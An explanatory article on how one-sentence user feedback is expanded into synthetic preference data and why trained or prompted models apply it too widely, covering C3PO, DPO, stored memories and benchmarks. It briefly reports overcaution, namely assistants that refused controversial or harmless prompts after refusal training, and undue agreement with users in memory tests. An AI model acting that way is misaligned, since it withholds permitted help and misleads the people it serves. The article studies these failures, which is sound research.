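# Overgeneralization when one piece of verbal feedback is turned into synthetic preference data

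## How one sentence of feedback becomes training data, and what can go wrong

Overgeneralization from verbal feedback happens when someone corrects a language model with a short sentence and the model applies the correction too widely. Researchers use "verbal feedback" to mean a short request, in ordinary language, for different answers. A user might write "keep my work emails short", or the staff of a chat service might note "be more concise with this user" about a customer. Some methods expand such a sentence into a set of examples and train the model on them, so that nobody has to repeat the request. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each possible next word is. The trained model may then also give short answers where nobody wanted them.

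"Keep my work emails short" and "Be more concise with this user" each have two parts, an effect and a domain. The effect is nearly the same in both, but the first domain is a kind of task and the second is a person, whatever that person asks for. A sentence's scope is the set of prompts its writer means it to cover. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) produced half of the test sentences in *RLVF*, the Stanford paper that named this problem, by telling GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to invent an effect and a domain and join them with a word like "when" or "for". One of their own examples was "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared".

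A request for a work email is usually recognizable from its wording, but the user's identity is not. Two customers can type the same question when only one of them wants a short reply. Applying the second sentence of feedback therefore requires identifying the user by something other than the question, either a name or note in the prompt or a switch outside the model.

### Why the sentence has to become examples

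Developers usually teach a model a preference by repeatedly showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual number of these judgements in the tens of thousands. A developer can pay for that many to make a model behave well in general, but a user who just wants shorter emails is unlikely to label even a few hundred pairs. A user who wants short work emails and long private ones, an example from Stephan and colleagues, would have to label pairs of both kinds. Either user could describe the preference in one sentence in a few seconds.

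Fine-tuning a model on the feedback sentence itself, such as "keep my work emails short", would mostly make the model more likely to produce those words. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) uses a toy case to show how fine-tuning differs from prompting. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next. Fine-tuning on the same list only teaches the model that such lists occur, so it won't predict 64 when the list isn't in its prompt. Changing how a model responds to requests for emails therefore requires training data that contains such requests, with answers.

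A person or a model therefore has to write those requests, and the choice of requests determines which prompts the feedback covers. In C3PO, a method from Stephan and colleagues, GPT-4 writes the prompts, and the model being corrected writes two answers to each: its usual one, then a revision that follows the feedback. The result is synthetic preference data, made up of preference pairs that each contain a prompt and two answers, with the better answer marked.

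Converting the feedback into preference pairs loses information. The sentence specifies work emails, but a preference pair contains only a request, a long email, a short email and a mark on the short one. It doesn't record the reason (length) or the condition (work). If the shorter text wins in every pair, "always write less" fits the data just as well as "write less in work emails". *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, arranges training methods by how much they compress feedback. Methods that keep the full critique are at one end, and preference methods, which reduce a verbal judgement to a single number, are at the other. The method in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) belongs near the uncompressed end because it trains a model directly on feedback text, without first turning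 the feedback into scores.

### Two losses and an adapter

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. The simpler of the two that matter here belongs to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to give high probability to a set of target answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the target answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data set. For the feedback about work emails, the target answers would be short work emails.

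SFT makes no use of the worse answer in a pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does. The older procedure first trained a separate reward model to predict people's choices and then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the pairs could pursue the same objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

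The better answer is $y^+$ and the worse one is $y^-$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before the update, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference model. The loss falls as the better answer's fraction grows relative to the worse answer's. Only this relative change matters, so the loss can fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the worse answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on the weights.

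The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the new model to the reference model, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the new model move further away. Older methods used an explicit penalty on drift, while DPO includes the reference model in the loss itself, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. If training has made the better email eight times as probable as before and the worse one an eighth as probable, the loss on that pair with $\beta = 1$ is about 0.016, and further training can reduce it only slightly. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is still about 0.51, not far below the 0.69 at which every pair starts, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart.

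Stephan and colleagues print the DPO loss without $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1, but they trained with $\beta = 0.1$, according to their appendix. Using the printed formula would therefore produce a much more cautious update than theirs.

Neither loss has a term for prompts that are missing from the data. If the data contain only work emails, how the model writes a birthday letter after training depends on how the weight changes generalize.

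Researchers often make that change with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that they train while the original weights stay fixed. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) replace a layer's output $W_0x$ with $W_0x + BAx$, where $x$ now stands for the layer's input, $W_0$ is the frozen weight matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W_0$. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

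Files of that size make it practical to keep one adapter for each customer. A service could load the "more concise" adapter only for the customer who gave that feedback, and everyone else would get the old model. But this doesn't limit the change to the right task, because the loaded adapter adds the term $BAx$ for every input that passes through the layer, whether or not it involves a work email. The model has to learn from the data to treat work emails differently.

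### Rules meant to hold everywhere

The idea of training an instruction into a model is older than the worry about scope. Context distillation trains a model to answer without an instruction as it would have answered with the instruction in its prompt. Askell and colleagues introduced it for a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. For a model that already follows instructions, *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the loss in a form equivalent to this one:

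$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(y \mid x, z)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Only the original model $\pi_0$ is given the instruction $z$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original model's. A common shortcut is to have the original model write answers with $z$ in the prompt, then run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those answers with $z$ removed.

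In this formula, the scope of the instruction depends on which prompts $x$ are averaged over, because the new model learns to imitate the instructed one on whatever prompts the trainer supplies. Askell and colleagues drew theirs from a large general corpus, which suited their purpose because they wanted an assistant that was always polite. This worked fairly well. Contractors who compared the two models preferred the prompted one to the distilled one only about 53% of the time. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) later set out a more general framework, with the fixed prompt as a special case. Recent work still tends to distil an instruction over a whole domain. For example, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) into a model using the training questions from one medical and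 one safety data set.

Constitutional AI, a method from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closer to generating synthetic data from a sentence. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model used the same principles to choose between two answers. The principles were meant to govern all of the assistant's behaviour, though in a footnote the researchers suggest adapting them to where and how people will use the model.

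Stephan and colleagues observe that both lines of work had mostly taught models universal rules of this kind. A rule like "always be nice" applies almost everywhere, so the question of scope seldom came up. However, Bai and colleagues report that their previous assistant often refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Evasion that was acceptable for those requests seems to have spread to related ones where it wasn't.

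### What overgeneralization looks like

A piece of feedback divides prompts into three groups. In-scope prompts are those whose answers the feedback should change. Near-scope prompts resemble in-scope ones in topic or wording, but their answers should stay the same. Out-of-scope prompts are unrelated to the feedback. The invented answers below show how a model might respond after overgeneralizing "keep my work emails short".

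| Group | Prompt | Answer after training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope | Email my team that the launch has moved to Thursday. | "The launch is now Thursday. Please adjust your plans." | Correct |
| Near-scope | Email my grandmother about my week in Lisbon. | "Lisbon was lovely. See you soon." | Overgeneralized: she should get a proper letter |
| Out-of-scope | Explain how vaccines work. | "They train your immune system." | Overgeneralized: the old model gave a full explanation |

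For "be more concise with this user" the near-scope case is stranger, because it can be the very same prompt from a different customer.

Stephan and colleagues tested the feedback that brochures for a healthcare clinic should use a question-and-answer format. They then gave the models a near-scope prompt to discuss how to develop a chatbot that helps patients choose health insurance. The original model replied with numbered steps. After DPO on in-scope pairs alone, the model replied with more than twenty questions and answers, most of them beginning "How does the chatbot handle". A third version, with unchanged weights and the feedback in its prompt, kept an ordinary structure but added an unrequested section about question-and-answer brochures, so the error can occur without training. The error is called over-personalization when a model makes it with a stored user preference that it reads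 from a prompt or memory.

Two other failures are easy to confuse with overgeneralization. A model can ignore the feedback, so that work emails stay long. Such a model has no spillover, so a low spillover score means little without the model's results on in-scope prompts. Training can also damage answers generally, making them repetitive, vague or wrong in ways unrelated to the feedback. The DPO answer about the chatbot shows both spillover, in the question-and-answer format it took from the feedback, and general damage, in its repetition. Stephan and colleagues score out-of-scope changes by how far an answer has moved towards or away from the feedback, so their score would count the format but not the repetition.

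There are three broad views of what to do.

One alternative is to show the model the feedback when it is relevant to a request, instead of training on it. Tayal and colleagues point out that feedback used at answer time leaves the model unchanged for later tasks. Anyone can therefore undo a mistake by deleting a line of text.

Another option is to train the model on the feedback, using both prompts where the answer should change and similar prompts where it should stay the same. Stephan and colleagues took this approach with C3PO, partly because a list of instructions in the prompt grows longer and takes more compute to process with every correction.

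The last view is that training on a sentence of feedback produces some spillover by default. In the comparison by Stephan and colleagues, the better the existing methods followed the feedback on in-scope prompts, the more they changed answers on out-of-scope ones.

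## The case for keeping the feedback outside the weights

Keeping feedback outside the weights means storing it as text and including it in the model's prompt. The text can go at the top of every prompt, or in a memory store from which a program picks notes for each request. Either way, the model receives the original wording, including the condition on when the feedback applies, which preference pairs leave out.

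Feedback stored as text is easier to withdraw than feedback trained into the weights, because a service only has to delete the line. A service can also unload a LoRA adapter, but if it trained one adapter on ten pieces of feedback, removing one piece means retraining on the other nine.

Feedback stored as text needs no training run, so it takes effect on the next request, and nobody has to decide in advance where it applies by writing example prompts. Storing it this way also suits feedback about a particular user, because the service can add "be more concise with this user" only to requests from that user's account.

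In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) object that training a fixed set of behaviours into a model prevents the people who later deploy it from making their own choices. They also consider it too expensive to build a new training set for every topic a deployment needs to avoid.

The most ambitious claim is that a model can judge case by case whether feedback is relevant. For example, an email to a former colleague about a holiday is close to a work email, so feedback about work emails might or might not apply. Training examples have to anticipate such cases, but a model that reads the feedback alongside the request could consider both when deciding. If models did this reliably, most overgeneralization would disappear without any change to the weights.

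### What it costs

The model must reread the stored text for every request. Two hundred notes of fifteen tokens (word fragments) each add 3,000 tokens even to an unrelated question, such as what the capital of Peru is. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) say that putting a user's memory at the start of the conversation as plain text is widespread practice, and their test profiles hold about 152 items each.

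Each note is in effect a conditional rule, so a longer list also gives the model more conditions to check. If the model judges each condition correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all the conditions in a list of twenty notes right only about 36% of the time. Notes can also conflict, as when a user wants short work emails but full background in anything sent to the finance department.

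A service can save tokens by selecting a few notes for each request. The program that selects them then partly determines where each note applies, before the model receives any input.

### Whether models can tell when a preference applies

Yoon and colleagues built BenchPreS to test this judgement. In one example, a user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat needs a letter asking a court clerk for a filing extension. The benchmark combines ten invented users with 39 formal writing tasks. Each user's memory contains mostly facts about their life, plus five preferences about answers, such as tone, emojis and what to call the user. Three of the researchers independently labelled whether each preference suited each task, and kept only the preferences on which all three agreed. The models then wrote the messages, and an automatic judge recorded which preferences appeared in them.

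The ten models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences that they should have left out. Google's Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the suitable preferences and 86% of the unsuitable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones. Every model could list all the preferences when asked, so forgetting was not the cause.

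Yoon and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that models strengthen or weaken all preferences together instead of selecting which to apply. The four models in their largest size class applied nearly the same share of suitable preferences, 87% to 89%, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. One model can therefore be far more selective than another and still apply about as many suitable preferences.

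The researchers also reduced misapplication by adding an instruction to include preferences that suited the task and suppress those that didn't. Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate fell from 86% to 13%, though its rate of suitable applications also fell by about four percentage points. GPT-5.2's misapplication rate fell to 22%, but DeepSeek V3.2's only fell from 61% to 41%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact rates are less informative than the size of the effect.

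Unlike the feedback "Keep my work emails short," a stored preference in BenchPreS, such as a humorous tone, doesn't specify a domain, so the model has to guess where the user wants it. Models may do better when the user states where a preference applies, though the prompted model in Stephan and colleagues' clinic example still overgeneralized.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can judge how much a stored preference should affect an answer, separately from whether it can write that answer. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to. The model labels the preference Ignore, Support (it can enrich the answer) or Dominate (the answer must reflect it).

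When the correct label was Ignore, people chose it 86% of the time, while four models chose it 6% to 38% of the time. The task was much harder with several preferences at once. People labelled all of them correctly in 73% of cases, and the models did so in 2% to 6%.

Feng and colleagues also report that stronger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but this pattern is doubtful because the smallest model in the comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. GPT-5 does fit the pattern, since it scored 12% and the older GPT-4.1 scored 28%.

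### Correct labels, wrong answers

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) found that models were much better than that at judging which preferences applied, but often failed to follow that judgement in their answers. They gave models a request and a list of stored preferences. In one condition, the model only labelled each preference Apply or Suppress. In another, it only wrote the answer and was told to consider which preferences were relevant.

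The experiments used BenchPreS and two versions of RPEval, one that states the preferences outright and one that implies them through past conversations. The main tests covered four open-weight models: Ministral-3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for leakage, meaning how strongly the answer reflected preferences it should have suppressed.

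On BenchPreS, Gemma correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress. Its answers to the same requests scored 9.44 out of 10 for leakage.

The 99% may not reflect case-by-case judgement, because every BenchPreS task is formal and a model could score well just by recognizing which preferences are informal. That shortcut is less useful on RPEval, where the four models correctly labelled 66% to 81% of the irrelevant preferences.

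That is still far above the 6% to 38% in Feng and colleagues' tests. Jang and colleagues merged Support and Dominate into Apply, which removed the mild middle option and may have changed how models chose. Combining the two labels doesn't by itself explain the gap, because labelling an irrelevant preference Support would still be wrong. The two teams also used different models and prompts, and Jang and colleagues translated the Chinese data into English. A model's measured ability to judge relevance seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

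Jang and colleagues divide the handling of a preference into three stages: determining whether the preference applies, choosing a label, and generating an answer that follows the label. A failure at any stage could cause the model to apply the preference where it doesn't belong, for example by putting a joke in a loan application.

The researchers tested for knowledge with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. If a probe works on preferences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the label. They recorded the activations at the end of each preference, both when the prompt asked for labels and when it asked for an answer.

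Probes trained on the labelling prompts also worked on the answering prompts. In the middle and later layers of the 14-billion-parameter Ministral, they ranked a random Apply preference above a random Suppress preference roughly 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%. So the information about whether to apply a preference was still present when the model had to answer, but this doesn't show that the model used it. The probes' confidence also did not reliably predict whether the model would behave correctly.

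The researchers separated deciding from generating by asking the model for the labels and then the answer in one response. They could then see whether the model had followed a wrong label or contradicted a right one. Following a wrong label was the more common error in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and data set.

Ministral-3-8B correctly labelled 84% of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when labelling was its only task, but only 19% when it also had to write the answer afterwards. More reasoning didn't reduce leakage in GPT-OSS-20B, which had a BenchPreS leakage score of 8.04 with a low reasoning budget and 8.06 with a high one.

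### The shift toward Apply

A model that gives worse labels may have lost some of its ability to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. Alternatively, it may still rank them correctly but say Apply too readily. Jang and colleagues separated these explanations with a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements. For each preference $i$ they computed a decision score from the model's own probabilities:

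$$s_i = \log p(\text{Apply}) - \log p(\text{Suppress})$$

A positive score favours Apply and a negative one favours Suppress. The researchers compared this score under three prompts that differed only in what was to follow the labels. One asked for nothing more, one for the fixed phrase "Task completed." and one for an answer to the user. They read the scores before the model had written any second step.

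Asking for an answer raised the average score in all twelve combinations, by 0.30 to 5.17. The fixed phrase changed it by between −1.07 and +0.19, so having a second step doesn't by itself explain the rise. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, the increase was 3.03, which multiplies the odds of Apply by about 21. The models' ability to rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones changed by no more than the researchers' margin for noise in eleven of the twelve combinations.

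Suppose a model only has to label a preference for jokes for a loan application, and the preference scores −2, so the model chooses Suppress. If the request for an answer adds 3, the score becomes +1 and the model chooses Apply. A preference for clear headings might also rise from +2 to +5, so it would still rank above the preference for jokes.

A uniform shift toward Apply should also make models label more of the suitable preferences correctly. In the earlier comparison of labelling alone with labelling before an answer, the share labelled correctly rose in only six of the twelve combinations and fell in five. Gemma's share on BenchPreS dropped from 88% to 64%. The prompts in that comparison were less closely matched, which may account for some of the difference, but the shift toward Apply is probably not the only problem.

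The researchers then tried to reverse it. They set aside 20% of the requests and used them to estimate one bias value for each model and data set:

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A^{G}-\mu_A^{D}) + (\mu_S^{G}-\mu_S^{D})\big], \qquad \tilde{s}_i = s_i - \lambda$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_S$ are the average scores for preferences whose correct labels are Apply and Suppress. The superscript $D$ marks the prompt for a decision only, and $G$ marks the prompt for both a decision and an answer. During answering, the model chose each label from the corrected score $\tilde{s}_i$ and then continued writing, with no change to its weights.

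On BenchPreS, subtracting $\lambda$ raised Ministral-3-8B's share of correct Suppress labels from 15% to 71%, and Gemma's from 86% to 95%. The effect on answers was smaller where the preferences were less obviously out of place. On the version of RPEval with stated preferences, leakage fell from 5.37 to 4.94 for Ministral-3-8B and from 5.37 to 5.03 for Qwen, but stayed at 4.68 for Gemma. The answers reflected suitable preferences as well as before or slightly better.

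These results support the claim that the shift causes some of the leakage. But the subtraction is awkward to use as a remedy, because it requires access to the model's probabilities and a set of correctly labelled examples from similar requests, which a user who has just typed one sentence of feedback doesn't have.

### Giving the decision to a separate component

A simpler fix is to separate the decision about preferences from the request for an answer. Jang and colleagues had the model label the preferences in one call, then gave it those labels in a second call that asked for the answer. The table gives their BenchPreS results, with leakage scored from 1 to 10 (lower is better).

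| Model | Correct Suppress labels when only labelling | Leakage when only answering | Leakage when labelling and answering in one call | Leakage with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 99% | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

For Gemma, writing the labels down first already removed most of the leakage, but its answers then reflected fewer of the suitable preferences. Separate calls avoided that loss. They helped less on RPEval with stated preferences, where leakage fell from 8.05–8.87 to 4.47–5.23. They also add the cost and delay of another model call to every request.

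Well before assistants had long-term memories, researchers proposed separate components for deciding when a correction applies. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) stored corrections outside a frozen model and trained a classifier to compare each new input with them. If one matched, a second model answered using that correction. Otherwise the original model answered, so the answer to an out-of-scope prompt stayed exactly the same unless the classifier mistakenly matched it to a correction. Developers can also test and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

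Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, made the condition part of the correction. Their patches were short rules of the form "if this holds, then do that", which they applied to tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. A gate estimated the probability $g$ that the condition held for an input $x$, and the system mixed two predictions accordingly:

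$$p(y \mid x) = g\,p_{\text{patch}}(y \mid x) + (1-g)\,p_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original prediction and $p_{\text{patch}}$ is the prediction that follows the rule. When $g$ is near 0, the patch has almost no effect. Both designs still require training, but developers train the scope component once, and each later correction is only text.

RP-Reasoner, a 2026 method from Feng and colleagues, has a similar division of labour but relies on prompting a general model. It lists possible intentions $i$ behind a request $q$, given the stored memory $m$, and ranks them using

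$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that a user with that intention would have phrased the request this way. To estimate it, the model writes the request such a user would ideally have made and compares it with the actual request. For example, someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned it. The second factor is how plausible the intention is for this user before they ask anything. The method ranks the intentions on each factor and picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks.

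RP-Reasoner raised the share of preferences handled correctly from 40% to 52% on RPEval, and from 55% to 83% on failure cases from a deployed commercial assistant. A plain reminder to check relevance lowered the share on those failure cases to 24%, although a similar instruction had worked well on BenchPreS. A service would therefore have to test such reminders on its own requests before relying on them.

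### When a search decides what the model sees

Many memory systems already influence scope through a retriever, which passes the model only the stored notes that resemble the request. This saves tokens, but resemblance is a poor guide to scope because near-scope prompts resemble in-scope ones by definition. A search for notes about emails will find "keep my work emails short" even when the user is emailing their grandmother.

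In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when such systems supply a model with stored memories. They built 1,700 test cases from long conversations involving 20 people, and human reviewers checked them. Of these, 318 ask about something unrelated to the memories and correspond to out-of-scope prompts. Another 100 are "baiting" questions, which look related but don't call for personal information, and these correspond to near-scope prompts. The memories are mostly about people's lives and interests, so the benchmark tests the use of personal information more than obedience to feedback.

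Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 on the unrelated questions and 99.6 on the baiting ones. A high score means the answer avoided needless personal references. With basic retrieval, the scores fell to 77.6 and 59.0. With MemU, a more elaborate memory system, they fell to 38.0 and 37.4. The retrievers kept returning notes even when nothing in the store was relevant.

Across six models and four memory systems, the overall score fell by between 26.2% and 61.1% relative to the same model without memory. These drops alone are weak evidence about scope, because over half of the test cases measure repetition across related questions, and others measure undue agreement with the user. The results for unrelated and baiting questions are better evidence.

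Hu and colleagues also tried filtering or condensing the retrieved notes before the model answered. The most effective methods raised the OP-Bench score by up to 20% but lowered performance on a separate test of remembering users by up to 8.5%. Gentler methods preserved that performance but raised the OP-Bench score by at most 6.7%. A service that filters more heavily to avoid spillover may therefore lose information the user wanted it to use.

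Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a fixed user profile from that of retrieved memories. They gave 13 models the same questions with no personal context, with a profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. Their 3,000 test cases include school and reasoning questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. Averaged over the models, personal context worsened the measures of irrelevant personalization by 45.9%, needlessly narrow suggestions by 41.7%, and undue agreement by 61.7%.

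In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on histories grounded in anonymized social-media activity and found that adding memory modules could increase over-personalization in one model and reduce it in another.

### Training a model to obey whatever the prompt says

Developers can also improve the model that reads the note by training a general skill, such as avoiding any topic the prompt forbids, and leaving the particular topic in the prompt. Castricato and colleagues used this approach in 2024 on what they called the Pink Elephant Problem, in which a chatbot is told to avoid one subject and discuss a related one, such as British universities but never American ones. Before this training, the OpenHermes models they used, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, mentioned the forbidden subject at least as often with the prohibition as without it.

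Their method, Direct Principle Feedback, starts with about 2,500 contrasting pairs such as Nike and Adidas. A model wrote conversations in which the chatbot mentioned the forbidden member of the pair, then criticized and rewrote the last reply to remove the mention. The rewritten reply was labeled as preferred over the original. The researchers produced 162,000 conversations this way and trained with DPO. They kept the test pairs out of the training data so that a model could not succeed by memorizing particular subjects.

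After training, the 13-billion-parameter model mentioned a subject that the prompt prohibited in 15% of test conversations, down from 34% before training. GPT-4 did so in 13%. A deployer could change which subject is prohibited by editing the prompt, with no further training.

Every training example seems to have included something for the chatbot to avoid. Castricato and colleagues cut each conversation at the chatbot's first mention of the forbidden subject and discarded conversations whose last reply did not mention it. They do not describe adding examples with no prohibition, or with one irrelevant to the conversation. In every pair that met their criteria, the preferred answer was the one that avoided the subject.

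Even so, the models did not start avoiding these subjects when the prompt contained no prohibition. The smaller model mentioned the subject in 33% of such test conversations before training and 34% afterwards, and the larger one stayed at 34%. This is probably because the training prompts contained the prohibition, so the models could learn to avoid a subject only when told to. The researchers also set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.5, a relatively high value that keeps the trained model closer to the original.

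This result covers prompts with no prohibition and doesn't show how precisely the models apply one when it is present. The test counted only mentions of the forbidden subject, so a chatbot told to avoid rugby could have avoided football as well without affecting its score.

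## The case for training it in: examples that mark where the feedback stops

Castricato and colleagues left the prohibition in the prompt, so their models had a cue for when to avoid a subject. But a model trained on "keep my work emails short" must recognize a work email from the request alone.

Stephan and colleagues argue that existing methods overgeneralize because nothing in their training constrains how the model answers prompts the feedback doesn't apply to. C3PO therefore adds such prompts to its training data, with answers that should not change.

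A larger experiment supports the diagnosis. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. They trained it on about 40,000 refusals and no examples of questions it should answer. Its refusal rate on the requests it was meant to refuse rose from 9% to 85%. On XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, its refusal rate rose from 2% to 74%.

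### How C3PO builds its data

C3PO's templates for writing prompts give GPT-4 only the feedback's domain, such as "work emails", and not the effect the user wants, such as shorter emails. GPT-4 therefore determines which requests count as work emails from the domain description alone.

GPT-4 first proposes 32 categories of prompts. Stephan and colleagues instruct it to make each category only slightly wider than the domain, so that it can easily generate prompts that fit the category but fall outside the domain. GPT-4 then reviews its list and widens any category that is too narrow. In one example from the template, the domain is direct messages on social media, and "Communicating with strangers via DM" becomes "Communicating with strangers".

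Within each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope prompts of one to three sentences, inventing names and facts to make them specific. In-scope prompts must be clearly inside the domain, so that a person applying the feedback would always have to edit the answer. Near-scope prompts must be closely related to the domain but clearly outside it, so that the person would never have to edit the answer. GPT-4 also checks and revises its near-scope prompts.

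Stephan and colleagues draw the out-of-scope prompts at random from the Open Instruction Generalist dataset, a public collection that ranges from mathematics problems to chat, rather than generating them with GPT-4. They use the same prompts for every piece of feedback.

The model being trained, Mistral-7B-Instruct in the experiments, then answers every prompt without seeing the feedback. Its answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts become training targets unchanged. For each in-scope prompt, the model sees its own answer again along with the feedback, explains what needs to change, and writes a revision. The revision becomes the better answer in a preference pair and the original becomes the worse one, so none of the training data is labeled by hand.

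Each piece of feedback gets 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts. The paper uses the same number for all three groups, which implies 960 in-scope prompts as well. That makes 30 in-scope and 30 near-scope prompts per category. The researchers randomly assign 80% of the prompts in each category to training and validation, and the rest to testing.

### Why random prompts are not enough

If a category covered only work emails, every prompt in it would be in scope, and GPT-4 couldn't write a near-scope one. A wider category, such as "telling people about a change of plan", can include both an email to a client and a note to a neighbour. Because the category contains both kinds of prompt, the model can't fit the data by shortening every message about a change of plan.

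The table compares four rules that a model might learn from data for "keep my work emails short".

| Possible rule | Fits the in-scope pairs | Fits random out-of-scope prompts | Fits the near-scope prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write less | Yes | No | No |
| Write less in every email | Yes | Mostly, since few of them ask for emails | No, because private emails stay long |
| Write less about anything to do with work | Yes | Mostly, since few of them concern the user's work | No, because work reports stay long |
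| Write less in work emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Random prompts rule out the crudest error, but they rarely distinguish the intended rule from similar rules. Adding a thousand more questions about history or algebra would help little, because a model that shortens all emails, even when it shouldn't, already answers those questions correctly.

López-Ávila and colleagues measured how much close neighbours help. They had a generator turn each harmful training prompt into two variants on the same subject: a paraphrase that the model should refuse and a harmless counterpart that it should answer. For example, one variant might ask for a message to mislead a group of voters, and the other for a neutral account of the same election. Adding 4,986 of the harmless counterparts to the training data reduced wrongful refusals on held-out counterparts from 33% to 4%. Correct refusals of harmful prompts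 also fell, from 92% to 88%.

With 1,539 test prompts on each side, the model made 443 fewer wrongful refusals but failed to refuse 64 more harmful requests. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is. For email length, the two errors are about equally harmless, so a similar trade-off would be a clear gain. However, the evidence comes from one topic and mostly one model, and it concerns a refusal policy rather than a user's style preference.

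Tests should include near-scope cases too. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, examined tests of systems that store corrected facts outside a model and decide when to use them. Singh tried every action such a system could take on 1,689 questions from three standard data sets. Ignoring the stored correction was never the only right choice, so a system with perfect judgement about when a correction applied scored no better than a fixed rule that always used one. Singh then withheld the relevant correction for half the questions, so that ignoring the remaining corrections was sometimes right. With this change, the system with perfect judgement scored 4.2 percentage points higher than the fixed rule.

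Singh also found that the system built for the study had the most trouble with questions about the same subject but a different fact, such as a person's birthplace after someone has corrected where that person works. These are the near-scope prompts of fact correction.

### A worked data set for "keep my work emails short"

The examples in this section are invented and did not come from C3PO. They show what its steps could produce for this feedback.

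| Category | In-scope prompt | Near-scope prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing something overdue | Email Priya in accounts to ask if she has paid Halden Print's £480 invoice. They want an answer by Friday. | Email my landlord to ask when he will repair the boiler. It broke on Monday. |
| Explaining a delay | Email our client Marcus that his order will arrive a week late because of a customs check. | Write a page for the staff handbook explaining why customs checks delay our orders. |
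| Thanking someone | Email my team to thank them for working on Saturday. | Email my old piano teacher to thank her for ten years of lessons. |

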